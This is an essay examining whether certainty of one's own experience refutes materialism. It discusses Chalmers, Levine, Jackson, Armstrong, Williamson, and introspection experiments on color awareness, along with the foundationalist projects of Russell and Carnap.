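# Certainty of One's Own Experience and the Materialist Account of Mind

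## The starting-point argument and the hard problem

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is the felt side of mental life. A mental state is an experience in this sense when there is something it is like to be in it. Someone who stubs a toe pulls the foot back and swears, and also feels pain. The pain is an experience, and so is seeing the red of a ripe tomato or smelling mothballs. Many mental states are not experiences. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of believing that Paris is in France while not thinking about it.

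Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, makes "fixed" precise using P for the complete physical truth about the world and Q for any truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. Materialism requires that P necessitate Q, meaning that there is no possible world in which P holds and Q does not. A materialist need not think that anyone could deduce Q from P by reasoning alone. Much of the debate depends on distinguishing what the physical facts necessitate from what a person could deduce from them.

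Many people think their own experience gives them a reason to reject materialism. They are surer of that experience than of anything else, and they learned their physics and brain science by looking, listening and reading, all of which involve experience. The starting-point argument holds that experience is the most certain datum and the source of all other knowledge, so no theory may deny it or leave it out. The claim of certainty goes back at least to Descartes, who, as Bensinger notes in *Consciousness*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, popularized the idea that people cannot be wrong about having an experience or about what is in it. The modern argument also draws on more recent work about why experience is so hard to explain.

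### The hard problem and the easy problems

The word "consciousness" covers several different things, and scientists can expect to explain most of them. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) lists some: telling stimuli apart and reacting to them, integrating information, reporting on one's own mental states, focusing attention, controlling behavior, and being awake rather than asleep. Chalmers called the problems of explaining these the easy problems. He meant easy in a relative sense, since he guessed that the details would take a century or two of difficult work. The problems are easy because each concerns the performance of some function, and finding a mechanism that performs a function is enough to explain it. For example, once neuroscientists know how the brain retrieves information about its own states and turns it into speech, they have explained how people can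 report those states.

The hard problem is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. Even if neuroscientists had explained every item on the list, it would still seem sensible to ask why the processing feels like anything to the person whose brain is doing it. Chalmers contrasts this with the gene. Someone who granted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, would have misunderstood the word "gene". The parallel complaint about experience does not look like a misunderstanding.

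Chalmers applied the distinction to two scientific theories. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness depends on groups of neurons oscillating together at 35 to 75 hertz, which might explain how the brain joins an object's color and shape into one representation. Bernard Baars had proposed a "global workspace" through which specialized processes share information with the rest of the system. Either theory might be correct about what it covers, but neither explains why combined or widely shared information should be felt. Koch had said in an interview that he preferred to set subjective feelings aside because they might have no scientific solution. Both theories are some thirty years old, but Chalmers's objection is to the form of the explanation, so it would also apply to a newer theory of the same form.

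Some philosophers deny that any further question remains. Daniel Dennett compared believers in the hard problem to a vitalist who insists that there is a "hard problem" of life, over and above growth, metabolism and reproduction. Chalmers replied in 2003 that real vitalists mostly doubted that physics could explain those functions, and that few of them thought anything further needed explaining. This reply answers the analogy but, as Chalmers concedes, does not establish that the further question about experience is a good one. He says the dispute usually comes down to an intuition that experience is there to be explained, and that this intuition rests on "a sort of observation" more than on argument. The hard problem therefore depends on how far a person's certainty of their own experience can be relied on as evidence.

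### The explanatory gap

A decade before Chalmers's distinction, Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, identified the problem by comparing the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibers. C-fibers are a type of nerve fiber, and philosophers use their firing as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain.

The statement that heat is the motion of molecules explains everything about heat except the feeling of warmth, which raises the same puzzle as pain. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes things feel warm, expands the mercury in a thermometer and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules can play that role. The statement that pain is the firing of C-fibers partly explains pain in the same way. A sharp object excites nerve endings, these excite the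 C-fibers, and the C-fibers set off avoidance. But people's concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibers makes their firing fit that feeling better than some other. Levine makes the same point about color. Given the full physical story of what happens in someone who sees red and the full story for green, it seems just as easy to imagine that each came with the other's experience.

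One could reply that all explanation stops somewhere. Levine considers the gravitational constant, whose value physicists do not derive from any deeper law, and agrees that nobody finds this unsatisfying. He answers that brute facts belong in basic physics, whereas experience appears only in highly organized systems, where a materialist should expect an intelligible mechanism. This answer is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because Levine admits that he has no theory of what makes something intelligible.

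Levine also argues that, because of the gap, we may be unable to tell whether creatures built differently from us feel pain as we do. His example is aliens who behave just as people in pain do but whose nervous systems run on hydraulic valves. They feel pain like ours if pain is "C-fiber firing or valve opening", but not if it is C-fiber firing alone, and Levine cannot see what evidence would decide between the two. He still says outright that the gap does not show materialism to be false, since it marks a limit on what people can explain or find out, and the facts might be entirely physical.

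### Mary and the zombies

Other philosophers have argued from the gap that materialism is false. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room, who studies the world through a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about color vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how the brain then causes a person to say "the sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees color, it seems obvious that she learns something new, namely what seeing color is like. Since she already had all the physical information, Jackson concluded that there is more to know and that physicalism is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, he has rejected the argument and defended physicalism since the late 1990s.

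A zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It complains of toothache in the same words as the person, but it feels no pain. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, and the argument against materialism doesn't require them to. Chalmers gives it three premises: zombies are conceivable; if they are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible (there could have been such a world, even if the laws of nature rule it out in this one); and if they are possible, experience is nonphysical. In the notation used earlier, a zombie world is one where P is true and Q is false, which is impossible if materialism is true.

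Jackson thought the argument from such duplicates was a poor way to persuade people, since some sincerely deny that the duplicates are possible, and he designed the Mary argument to rest on something harder to dispute. Both arguments start from a gap in what someone can know or conceive and conclude that there is a gap in what exists. A materialist can therefore accept the claim about Mary's knowledge but reject the conclusion about what exists. On this view, Mary comes to know a fact she already knew in a new way.

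### The argument step by step

With that background, the starting-point argument runs:

1. I am certain that I am having an experience.
2. All my other knowledge, physics included, rests on experience.
3. No theory may overturn the datum it rests on.
4. So no acceptable theory denies experience.
5. Materialism denies experience or leaves it out.
6. So materialism is false or incomplete.

Each of the early steps has had well-known defenders. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) defended the first, writing that people are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world. He added that he could not prove it exists, because everyone knows about it more directly than any proof would allow. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, the physicist Arthur Eddington (1928) gave a version of the second, writing that mind is "the first and most direct thing in our experience" and that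 people infer matter from it. The newsletter *Book Freak 217 The Nature of the Physical World* picks out this line as one of the book's main ideas. The third step rests on a worry about self-defeat. If the evidence for a theory consists of experiences, and the theory implies that there are none, anyone who accepts it seems to lose their reason for doing so. The fourth step follows from the others and matches the first rule Chalmers set himself in 1996, which was to take consciousness seriously, without denying it or redefining it as something else.

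Even if all four are true, nothing follows yet about materialism, because a materialist can believe in experience as firmly as anyone. The philosopher Galen Strawson is the clearest example. In *Realistic Materialist Monism*, Strawson (1999) assumes that everything in the universe is physical in every respect and also grants that experience is real. In a 2006 paper he went further and said that no one who denies experience is a "real physicalist", because the existence of experience is more certain than the existence of anything else. A self-described physicalist thus accepts the first step of the starting-point argument. Smart (2006), a more conventional materialist, also accepts in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson* that he has an experience when a red tomato is in front of him in bright light, but he denies that the experience has any nonphysical qualities. Being certain of seeing red does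 not make someone certain that seeing red is nonphysical.

The argument therefore depends on its fifth step, which combines the charge that materialism denies experience with the charge that it leaves experience out. If materialists had to deny experience, the first four steps would refute them. But those steps don't mention leaving experience out, so the second charge needs separate support, which the arguments about Mary, zombies and the explanatory gap are meant to provide. These arguments support different conclusions. Jackson's argument about Mary, if it works, shows that some facts are missing from the physical story, which would make materialism false because it claims to cover all the facts. Levine's argument about the explanatory gap shows only that something is missing from the explanation, and a materialist could admit that and call materialism unfinished.

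The main replies part company over which step to reject:

- Materialists who accept experience reject step 5, because a theory on which pain is a brain state has pain in it.
- Philosophers who treat experience as the inner nature of matter, Strawson among them, also reject step 5, but they do so by widening "physical" to take in more than physics describes.
- Analytic functionalists, who define experience by what it does, reject step 5 on the ground that an explanation of the functions leaves nothing out.
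- Strong illusionists, who hold that experience in the phenomenal sense does not exist but seems to, reject step 1, and so they take on the meta-problem, the task of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain.
- Critics of the argument's theory of knowledge reject step 2 or step 3, and they need not be materialists at all.

The functionalist and the illusionist are closer than the list suggests. Chalmers regards the difference between functionalists of this kind and people who deny consciousness outright as a matter of terminology, since both agree that people can access, report and control their own states and deny that people are conscious in any further sense. This exposes a weak point in the argument, which needs "experience" to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 5. If it means a set of functions, almost everyone will grant step 1, but step 5 is false. If it means something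 beyond the functions, step 5 could be true, but illusionists dispute step 1.

### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey covered several of these points. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The figures below, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, show the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer, excluding those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

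| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32%, other 17% | 1,733 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | yes 62%, no 30%, other 8% | 998 |
| Consciousness | functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% | 1,020 |
| Zombies | inconceivable 16%, conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24%, other 24% | 1,610 |

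In the third row, functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, while identity theorists hold that it is a type of brain state. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical, panpsychists that it is present in the basic constituents of matter, and eliminativists that it does not exist. The survey put the questions on consciousness and the hard problem to only a sixth of respondents by default, and most of the answers came from people who volunteered for extra questions, so those two rows are less reliable than the others.

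Twice as many philosophers accept the hard problem as reject it, which is close to the "two or three to one" that Chalmers reported from informal surveys in 1996. Far fewer reject physicalism than accept the hard problem. Unless the volunteers were very unusual, a fair number of philosophers must accept both the hard problem and physicalism, a combination that the starting-point argument is supposed to rule out. The most popular answer to the zombie question, that zombies are conceivable but not possible, also suggests that many philosophers combine the two. People who hold this view accept that there is a gap in our understanding but deny that there is one in reality.

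Panpsychism was not an option in the 2009 survey. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a blog post on the later survey's results, welcomes its addition but points out that only 2% of respondents said that particles are conscious, far fewer than chose panpsychism. The post explains this mismatch by saying that people answered the question about particles with the evidence from brain science in mind, and the question about panpsychism by asking what would best solve the hard problem.

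## What exactly a person can be certain of

The starting-point argument begins with the claim "I am certain that I am having an experience". "Certain" has several meanings, and the claim is easier to defend on some than on others.

Moon's *Certainty* distinguishes psychological certainty, which is being sure of something, from epistemic certainty, which depends on how good a person's grounds are. A person can be sure without good grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can also have the best possible grounds without feeling sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines three more terms philosophers use for what is special about a person's knowledge of their own mind.

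| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological certainty | The person is completely sure | Fred is sure that all vaccines are dangerous, though he has no good evidence |
| Epistemic certainty | The belief has the best standing a belief can have | A nervous student proves a simple theorem correctly but still hesitates over it |
| Infallibility | A person cannot form the belief by introspection unless it is true | Believing, from how one feels, that one is in pain |
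| Incorrigibility | Nobody else could have grounds for correcting the belief | Believing that one is picturing a blue jay |
| Self-intimation | A person cannot be in the state without knowing it | A pain that cannot go unnoticed |

A defender might offer the last three examples, but each is open to dispute. Terminology also varies. David Armstrong, an Australian materialist, and David Chalmers both use "incorrigible" for what the encyclopedia calls "infallible".

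People's confidence that they are conscious gives the argument little support, since Fred is just as sure about vaccines. The argument needs epistemic certainty, and one way to get it is to show that beliefs about present experience are infallible. Incorrigibility would not be enough, because a belief that nobody else can correct may still be false. The argument does not need self-intimation, the claim that people are aware of every experience they have. Armstrong described a truck driver who "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving and realizes that he has been unaware of what he was doing. If he was seeing the road all along, some experiences go unnoticed, but it doesn't follow that he ever believed he was having an experience that he wasn't having.

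### The cogito

Descartes tried to doubt everything, and imagined a demon that fed him false appearances. The demon could make him wrong about the whole physical world but not about his own existence, because no demon can deceive someone who does not exist. This argument is known as the cogito, from the Latin for "I think, therefore I am". Descartes also held that even if nothing he perceived was real, he certainly seemed to see, to hear and to be warmed.

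Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, objected to the "I" in Descartes's "I think". He argued that Descartes was entitled to say only that there is thinking, much as people say that there is lightning. Russell (1912), in *The Existence of Matter*, made a similar point about looking at a table. He wrote that the only thing certain at once is that "a brown colour is being seen". He granted that something must be doing the seeing, but said it might last only a moment and be different from whatever has the next experience.

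The remaining claim is very small. It concerns the present moment and implies nothing about whether there is a table, whether the same person was there yesterday, or whether the seeing is an event in a brain. Russell first said that some immediate experiences seem "absolutely certain", but he ended the chapter by allowing that any belief, including this one, might be mistaken.

The cogito also supports a claim about thought better than a claim about experience. Doubting whether one is thinking is a form of thinking, so the doubt must be mistaken. But someone who doubts whether they are in pain need not be in pain, and someone who doubts whether there is any experience at all is having one only if doubting feels like something. Most people will say that it does, but they learn this by attending to their own doubting, not from the logic of the cogito. A zombie could recite the same reasoning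 and wrongly conclude that it was having an experience, though it would be right that it was thinking if thinking is a matter of what a state does. Anyone who thinks that people are certain of experience therefore has to explain how attending to an experience could make them certain of it.

### When the experience is part of the belief

Few philosophers now think people are infallible about their own minds in general. People are poor judges of whether they are jealous, and they can be in love without realizing it. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that people can be wrong about sensations too. He imagined interrogators who press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times and then secretly use an ice cube. The spy would at first think he felt pain because he expected another burn.

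Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, defends infallibility for a much narrower group of beliefs. Someone looking at a tomato can think of their color experience as the kind that red things usually cause in them, or simply as "this quality, whatever it is". Neither thought requires knowing what the experience is like. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could think about the experiences that red things cause before ever having one. When she sees a tomato, she can attend to her experience and form a new concept of it, which Chalmers labels R. A phenomenal concept is one that a person uses to think of an experience by having or recalling it, and Chalmers calls R a direct phenomenal concept. The experience is part of R and gives it its content, as well as causing Mary to form it. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, reports that the philosopher Katalin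 Balog compares this to quotation. The experience is part of the thought about it, just as a word inside quotation marks is part of the expression that refers to it.

Suppose Mary thinks "this quality is R", and that "this quality" and R come from a single act of attention. Her belief cannot be false, because the same quality fixes the meaning of both terms. Chalmers admits that this is true more or less by definition. His substantial claim is that people have such beliefs. To support it, he imagines Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. When she leaves her room, she learns something different from what Mary learns. Chalmers thinks the most natural explanation is that what each woman believes depends on the experience itself.

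This account can explain cases like the spy's. He mistakenly applies an older concept, "pain", to a sensation that it does not fit. If he also formed a direct concept of the sensation, it would be a concept of cold, and the belief containing it would be true. Direct beliefs also have content, unlike "this is this". Mary's belief, for example, rules out that she is having the experience other people have when they look at grass.

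The infallibility that results is limited, as Chalmers acknowledges:

- Ordinary beliefs such as "I am in pain" use older concepts and can be false.
- People can be wrong in thinking that they are *not* having a certain experience.
- Many experiences pass without anyone forming a belief about them, so they are not self-intimating.
- A person can be wrong about whether a belief is of the infallible kind. Chalmers imagines Nancy, who tries to pick out the exact shade of a patch and has not noticed that it contains two shades of red. No single shade answers to her thought, but she may suppose that she has formed a direct belief.

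A person also cannot put such a belief into words that others fully share, because public words for experiences get their meaning from outside things such as tomatoes. Someone whose belief is infallible can therefore report it only with words such as "red" or "cold", which can be wrong.

Chalmers then asks why nobody can form a direct concept of a height. If an object two meters tall looks one meter tall, the viewer ends up with a concept of one meter, so the experience shapes the concept, not the height. He infers that people have a special relation to their experiences, which, like Russell, he calls acquaintance. For Russell, people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on any knowledge of truths about it. In Chalmers's account, acquaintance makes direct concepts possible and gives a person some justification for the beliefs they form with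 them, although confusion can override that justification. Acquaintance is not itself a belief or a piece of knowledge.

Acquaintance would explain how attending to an experience can do what the cogito cannot. But Chalmers infers acquaintance from the existence of direct concepts, and his argument for those concepts assumes phenomenal realism, the view that experience exists in the sense that gives rise to the hard problem. His account therefore shows how someone who has experiences could be infallible about them, but it gives someone who denies having any no reason to reconsider. It does not count against materialism either, since many materialists, as Chalmers points out, are phenomenal realists. Acquaintance would count against these materialists only if combined with something like revelation, the thesis that having an experience also shows you its nature.

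### Armstrong's argument that they are distinct

Armstrong argued in 1963 that introspection could never be infallible, because a person's awareness of a mental state is distinct from the state itself. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, puts the argument in two premises. The first is that if two things share no parts, constituents or members, either could exist without the other. The second is that a belief that one is having an experience shares none of these with the experience. So the belief could exist without the experience, in which case it would be false.

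Armstrong took the principle behind his argument from Hume. Frank Jackson offered a counterexample: a husband and his wife are distinct, but "I am a husband" entails "I have a wife". Barz replies that the entailment comes from describing the man as a husband. Prince Philip could have existed even if Queen Elizabeth had never been born, though not as her husband. This reply seems right. If Barz's defense of the principle holds in general, Armstrong's argument depends on whether an experience can be part of a belief. Armstrong assumes that it cannot, but on Chalmers's account an experience is part of a direct belief.

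Materialists can accept or reject the claim that people are infallible about their own experiences. Armstrong attacked infallibility partly because he thought it was incompatible with materialism, but others have disagreed. According to Barz, Brian Weatherson has proposed that the same brain states make up both a feeling and a belief about it. If so, the belief could not occur without the feeling, and both would be physical.

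Armstrong also objected that if you can't be wrong, you can't be right either. He thought it makes sense to speak of gaining knowledge only where a person could have failed to gain it. Direct beliefs avoid this objection at least in part, because although Mary can't be wrong once she has formed hers, she could have had a different experience and so a different belief.

Separating an experience completely from the awareness of it also has odd results. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, imagines a chamber that makes people wrong about their own sensations for ten minutes. On one setting they are in agony but are aware of it as pleasure, and remember it that way afterward. On the other they feel intense pleasure but take it for agony. Shabasson expects everyone to choose agony that seems like pleasure, and concludes that if awareness can be this wrong, the underlying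 experience makes no difference to what things are like for anyone. The choice is less obvious than he suggests. If seeming pleasant is itself a pleasant feeling, the person in the chamber does have a pleasant experience, and their awareness of it is not mistaken. If it is only a belief with no feeling of its own, the person spends ten minutes in agony while believing otherwise, and many people would not choose that. The example does show that a large error about a simple sensation is hard to make sense of, which helps explain why infallibility appeals to people.

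### From dawn to noon

In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson attacked a different kind of security. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be a good candidate, and his argument is meant to show that not even feeling cold is luminous. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets the argument out with a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into milliseconds. If dawn is at six o'clock there are 21.6 million of them, and she notices no change from any one to the next. The argument uses four claims:

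1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
4. If she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at the next.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. Claim 4 then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. By claim 3 she knows this too, so by claim 4 she feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating these steps for 21.6 million rounds implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. Claims 1 and 2 are part of the story, so either claim 3 or claim 4 is false. Williamson rejects claim 3, which says that feeling cold is luminous.

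Most of the dispute is about claim 4, which rests on the idea that knowledge requires more than being right by luck. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who thinks they are looking out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but is really looking at a screen on which a prankster is projecting an image of rain. This person does not know that it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, the woman can't tell her last moment of feeling cold apart from the next moment, so she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold when she no longer did.

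In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that the argument works only if a person's beliefs about a feeling can diverge radically from it even under ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. Her belief that she has the feeling might stop at exactly the moment the feeling does. Srinivasan replies that this would not be enough to defend luminosity, because the belief could still have outlasted the feeling in a very similar situation. This reply depends on the psychological claim that people's dispositions to form beliefs are too coarse to track every tiny change in how they feel.

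Direct concepts offer another reply to Williamson. In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan accepts that feeling cold is not luminous but says that Williamson chose the wrong example. Let F be the woman's direct concept of exactly how she feels at one moment. As soon as the feeling changes, she no longer has F, so she cannot falsely believe that she feels F. Claim 4 fails when "cold" is replaced by F, because she may know that she feels F at one millisecond and feel slightly different at the next. This seems to work, but it makes what she knows extremely specific and short-lived. She can know that she feels *this* way, but she can still be wrong about whether feeling this way counts as feeling cold, because that is a matter of classification.

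Even if Williamson is right, his argument shows only that there is at least one moment when the woman feels cold without being in a position to know it, most likely near the borderline between feeling cold and not feeling cold. It gives no reason to doubt that she knows she is cold at dawn, when she is freezing.

The argument also has trouble with the condition of having any experience at all. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, points out that it applies only to conditions that people can gain or lose by imperceptible steps, and argues that judging and deliberating may therefore escape it. Williamson's own generalization adds that the person must be able to consider the condition throughout the change. Someone going under an anesthetic may well lose experience gradually. But for the argument to apply, they would have to keep carefully considering whether they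 were having an experience until after they had stopped having any. That is impossible if careful consideration is always an experience for human beings. A phenomenal realist may reply that a zombie could consider the question without experience. But even if zombies are possible, the laws of nature rule them out in this world, so they are hardly similar enough to people for the argument to use them.

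### Experiments on introspective error

Whether people could be wrong about their experience is a separate question from how often they are. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested the common impression that color fills the whole visual field. They put 160 people in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze and told them only to explore a series of real scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal. The first four scenes were normal. The fifth stayed in full color for 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, the color faded everywhere except around the point where the person was looking, and the scene stayed that way for the last 8 seconds. The patch of color moved with the person's eyes.

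The experimenters then asked four questions, beginning with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colors had been different. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to everything and still said, once shown the effect, that they had missed it. There were 40 people for each size of patch:

| Radius of the colored patch | Share who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
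| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A radius of 10° is about 10 centimeters at arm's length, and a patch of that size covers less than 5% of the visual field. When the experimenters drew attention to the gray surroundings, every participant could see them, so the eye's limited color vision at the edges of the visual field does not explain the result. In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when the color disappeared. On average, they stopped detecting the change reliably once the colored patch reached a radius of about 37.5°, which is less than a third of the visual field.

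Cohen and colleagues conclude that people's sense of a richly colored visual world is largely incorrect. This is the most natural reading of the results, but there are others. The participants may have experienced the gray and forgotten it, or experienced it without being able to report it, and the researchers concede that their method may be unable to rule this out. They think forgetting is unlikely because the loss of color was so large and the questions came immediately afterward. If the participants did experience gray without noticing it, the result counts against self-intimation more than against infallibility. Alternatively, the brain may fill in the missing color from what it expects, in which case people may be right about how colorful their experience is and wrong only about the scene in front of them. In a conference abstract from the same group, *Predictive scene memory enhances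 peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) report that memory of a scene makes people more aware of color in their peripheral vision. Color awareness therefore seems to depend partly on what people already know about a place, but this does not settle whether they experience the remembered color or only know about it.

Other findings concern mistakes about abilities and the causes of choices, which people can make while being right about everything they are experiencing. People often miss large changes in a scene that coincide with a blink or another brief disruption. Daniel Levin and colleagues found in 2000 that people overestimate their ability to notice such changes, and many predicted they would notice ones that viewers usually miss. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People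 chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and those who were asked about it denied that it had mattered. They were wrong about what caused their choice, but not necessarily about how the stockings looked or felt.

Eric Schwitzgebel's case comes closer to the starting-point argument because it concerns current experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people make gross errors even about their current visual experience. Most people assume that their visual field is broad and stable, and hazy only at the borders. When they direct their attention away from the center, they find that only a surprisingly small part of it is clear. This is good evidence that untrained introspection is unreliable about detail. But people correct the mistake by introspecting more carefully,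 so it is no reason to distrust introspection altogether.

### From the details to the bare claim

People can be very wrong about the color and clarity of their experience, but the evidence does not show that they could be wrong about having any. Someone who misjudges how much color there is in an experience is still having one, just as someone who badly misjudges the size of a crowd can still be right that there are people in the square.

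Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, distinguish introspecting *that* something is so, for instance that one's whole visual field is in color, from simply being aware of the experience itself. They warn that evidence that people often get the facts wrong is not automatically evidence against the simpler awareness. Still, anyone who uses that awareness to support the starting-point argument has to put it into a claim, and a more detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. "My visual field is colored to its edges" is probably false for most people much of the time. "I feel cold" is usually safe, except in borderline cases, and "There is some experience" avoids both problems.

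The experiments do not prove the bare claim either. Cohen and colleagues measured what people could report, and a strong illusionist can accept every figure as a measure of how much color information was available for report. These measurements could not show whether there is also phenomenal experience. Most people find it obvious that there is, although the illusionist François Kammerer disputes that this obviousness is good evidence.

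The first step of the starting-point argument is about as secure as any belief can be, as long as "experience" is a neutral word for whatever is happening when someone feels cold or sees red. Neither the cogito nor direct phenomenal concepts make anyone certain that this is anything more than the workings of the brain.

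## Whether all other knowledge rests on experience

The second step of the starting-point argument is that everything else a person knows, including physics, rests on experience. Taken literally, this is too broad. Someone who proves that there is no largest prime number has to be awake and probably has to look at some symbols, but the steps of the proof, rather than the look of the symbols, support the conclusion. The argument does not need to cover mathematics, though, because the case for materialism comes mainly from physics and brain science, which depend on observation.

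A bigger difficulty is that "rests on" can mean at least three things. Suppose a chemist dips litmus paper into a liquid, sees the paper turn red and concludes that the liquid is an acid.

- On the causal reading, seeing the red strip causes the chemist's belief.
- On the evidential reading, seeing the red strip gives the chemist a good reason for the belief.
- On the premise reading, the chemist has a belief about their own experience, such as "I seem to see red", and infers from it that the strip is red and the liquid is an acid.

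The premise reading is a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and support all the rest. The starting-point argument sounds strongest on this reading. If physicists had inferred all of physics from premises like "I seem to see red", a physical theory implying that nobody has ever seemed to see anything would contradict every premise that supported it.

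The causal reading has no such consequence. People can learn about an earthquake from a newspaper even if everything they believe about printing presses is false. On the evidential reading, whether the consequence follows depends on what the evidence is. If the chemist's evidence is that the strip turned red, that is a fact about paper, which materialism does not dispute. If the evidence is the experience of seeing red, a theory that denied experience would rule it out, but a theory on which experiences are brain processes would not.

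Twentieth-century philosophers mostly disputed whether people infer, or at least could infer, the rest of their knowledge from beliefs about experience. Hardly anyone disputes that the chemist had to see the strip, or that seeing it was a good reason to believe the liquid is an acid.

### Russell's inference to matter

In *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell starts with sense-data, the colors, shapes, sounds and feelings of hardness that a person is immediately aware of. He asks whether they are signs of anything else. Ten people at a dinner table seem to see the same tablecloth, which suggests that one cloth causes ten similar sets of sense-data. But anyone who reasons this way already assumes that the other nine people exist, while knowing them only through sense-data. Russell concludes that the inference has to start from one person's private experience.

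Russell admits that nothing in private experience could prove that matter exists, since there is no contradiction in supposing that all of life is a dream. He argues instead that matter is the simpler hypothesis. If a cat appears in one part of a room and later in another, a real cat would have walked across while nobody was looking, but a cat that was only a set of sense-data would have stopped existing and then reappeared somewhere else. A real cat would also explain why the cat seems hungry between meals, since a patch of color can't be hungry. Other people are even harder to explain away, because it is very difficult to hear someone talk and suppose that there is no thought behind the words.

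Russell did not think that anyone comes to believe in matter by this route. He called the belief instinctive, because people find it already in themselves when they begin to reflect, and he offered the inference as a defense of it. He also held that the only good reason to reject one instinctive belief is that it clashes with others. So although he was surer of sense-data than of tables, he thought the belief in tables had some worth even before anyone derived it from sense-data.

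In *The Sense-Data Language and External World Skepticism*, Warren defends a present-day version of this project. Warren introduces sense-data by extending ordinary language so that someone who seems to see a red apple may say they are directly aware of a "seeming-red-apple", whether or not there is an apple in front of them. Warren then argues that the external world best explains the patterns in these sense-data. Warren reports that fewer than 1% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted sense-data, and only 4% leaned toward accepting them.

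Some defenders of sense-data define them as nonphysical, but Warren thinks philosophers should begin by leaving open whether sense-data are physical. So even if all knowledge starts from sense-data, the best explanation of them might be materialist.

### Carnap's two starting points

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap took the project furthest in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World, 1928), usually known as the *Aufbau*. He wanted to show that every concept in science could be defined from a few basic ones, and the system he worked out in most detail was based on the experiences of a single person.

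According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, each basic element in Carnap's system is everything a person experiences at one moment, not yet divided into sights, sounds and feelings. Carnap chose these elements rather than single patches of color partly because Gestalt psychologists had found that people experience wholes before they pick out parts. He used one basic relation, which holds when the person remembers an earlier experience as partly similar to a later one. For example, the earlier experience might include dark blue at the upper left of the visual field, and the later one light blue just below it.

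Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, lays out the steps that follow:

1. Carnap groups together experiences that share a quality, such as a blue spot in a certain place.
2. He groups the qualities into senses, and picks out vision as the only sense with five dimensions. Three of these are for color (hue, saturation and brightness) and two are for position in the visual field.
3. He assigns colors to points in physical space, which gives him physical objects.
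4. From physical objects he goes on to other people and their experiences.

The third step breaks down because, as *Quine's Argument from Despair* explains, a single experience cannot settle what color to assign to a point in space. The experience might be a hallucination, and whether it is depends on how well it fits with all the others, including later ones. Carnap could only list conditions that the whole assignment of colors should meet as far as possible, and such a list is not a definition.

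In the *Aufbau*, Carnap started from private experience because he wanted his definitions to follow the order in which people come to know things. But he repeatedly wrote that a system with a physical basis was just as legitimate, and Friedman argues from this that many readers are wrong to take the book as an attempt to show that all knowledge is really about private experience. A physical system could start from subatomic particles or points of space-time and define everything else from them, including private experience. Carnap preferred a physical basis for empirical science because he thought only the physical domain had clear regularities. He also suggested that, once neuroscience had advanced far enough, people might detect their own inner states through the brain processes that accompany them. Looking back on the book, he described the various philosophical languages as "merely modes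 of speech".

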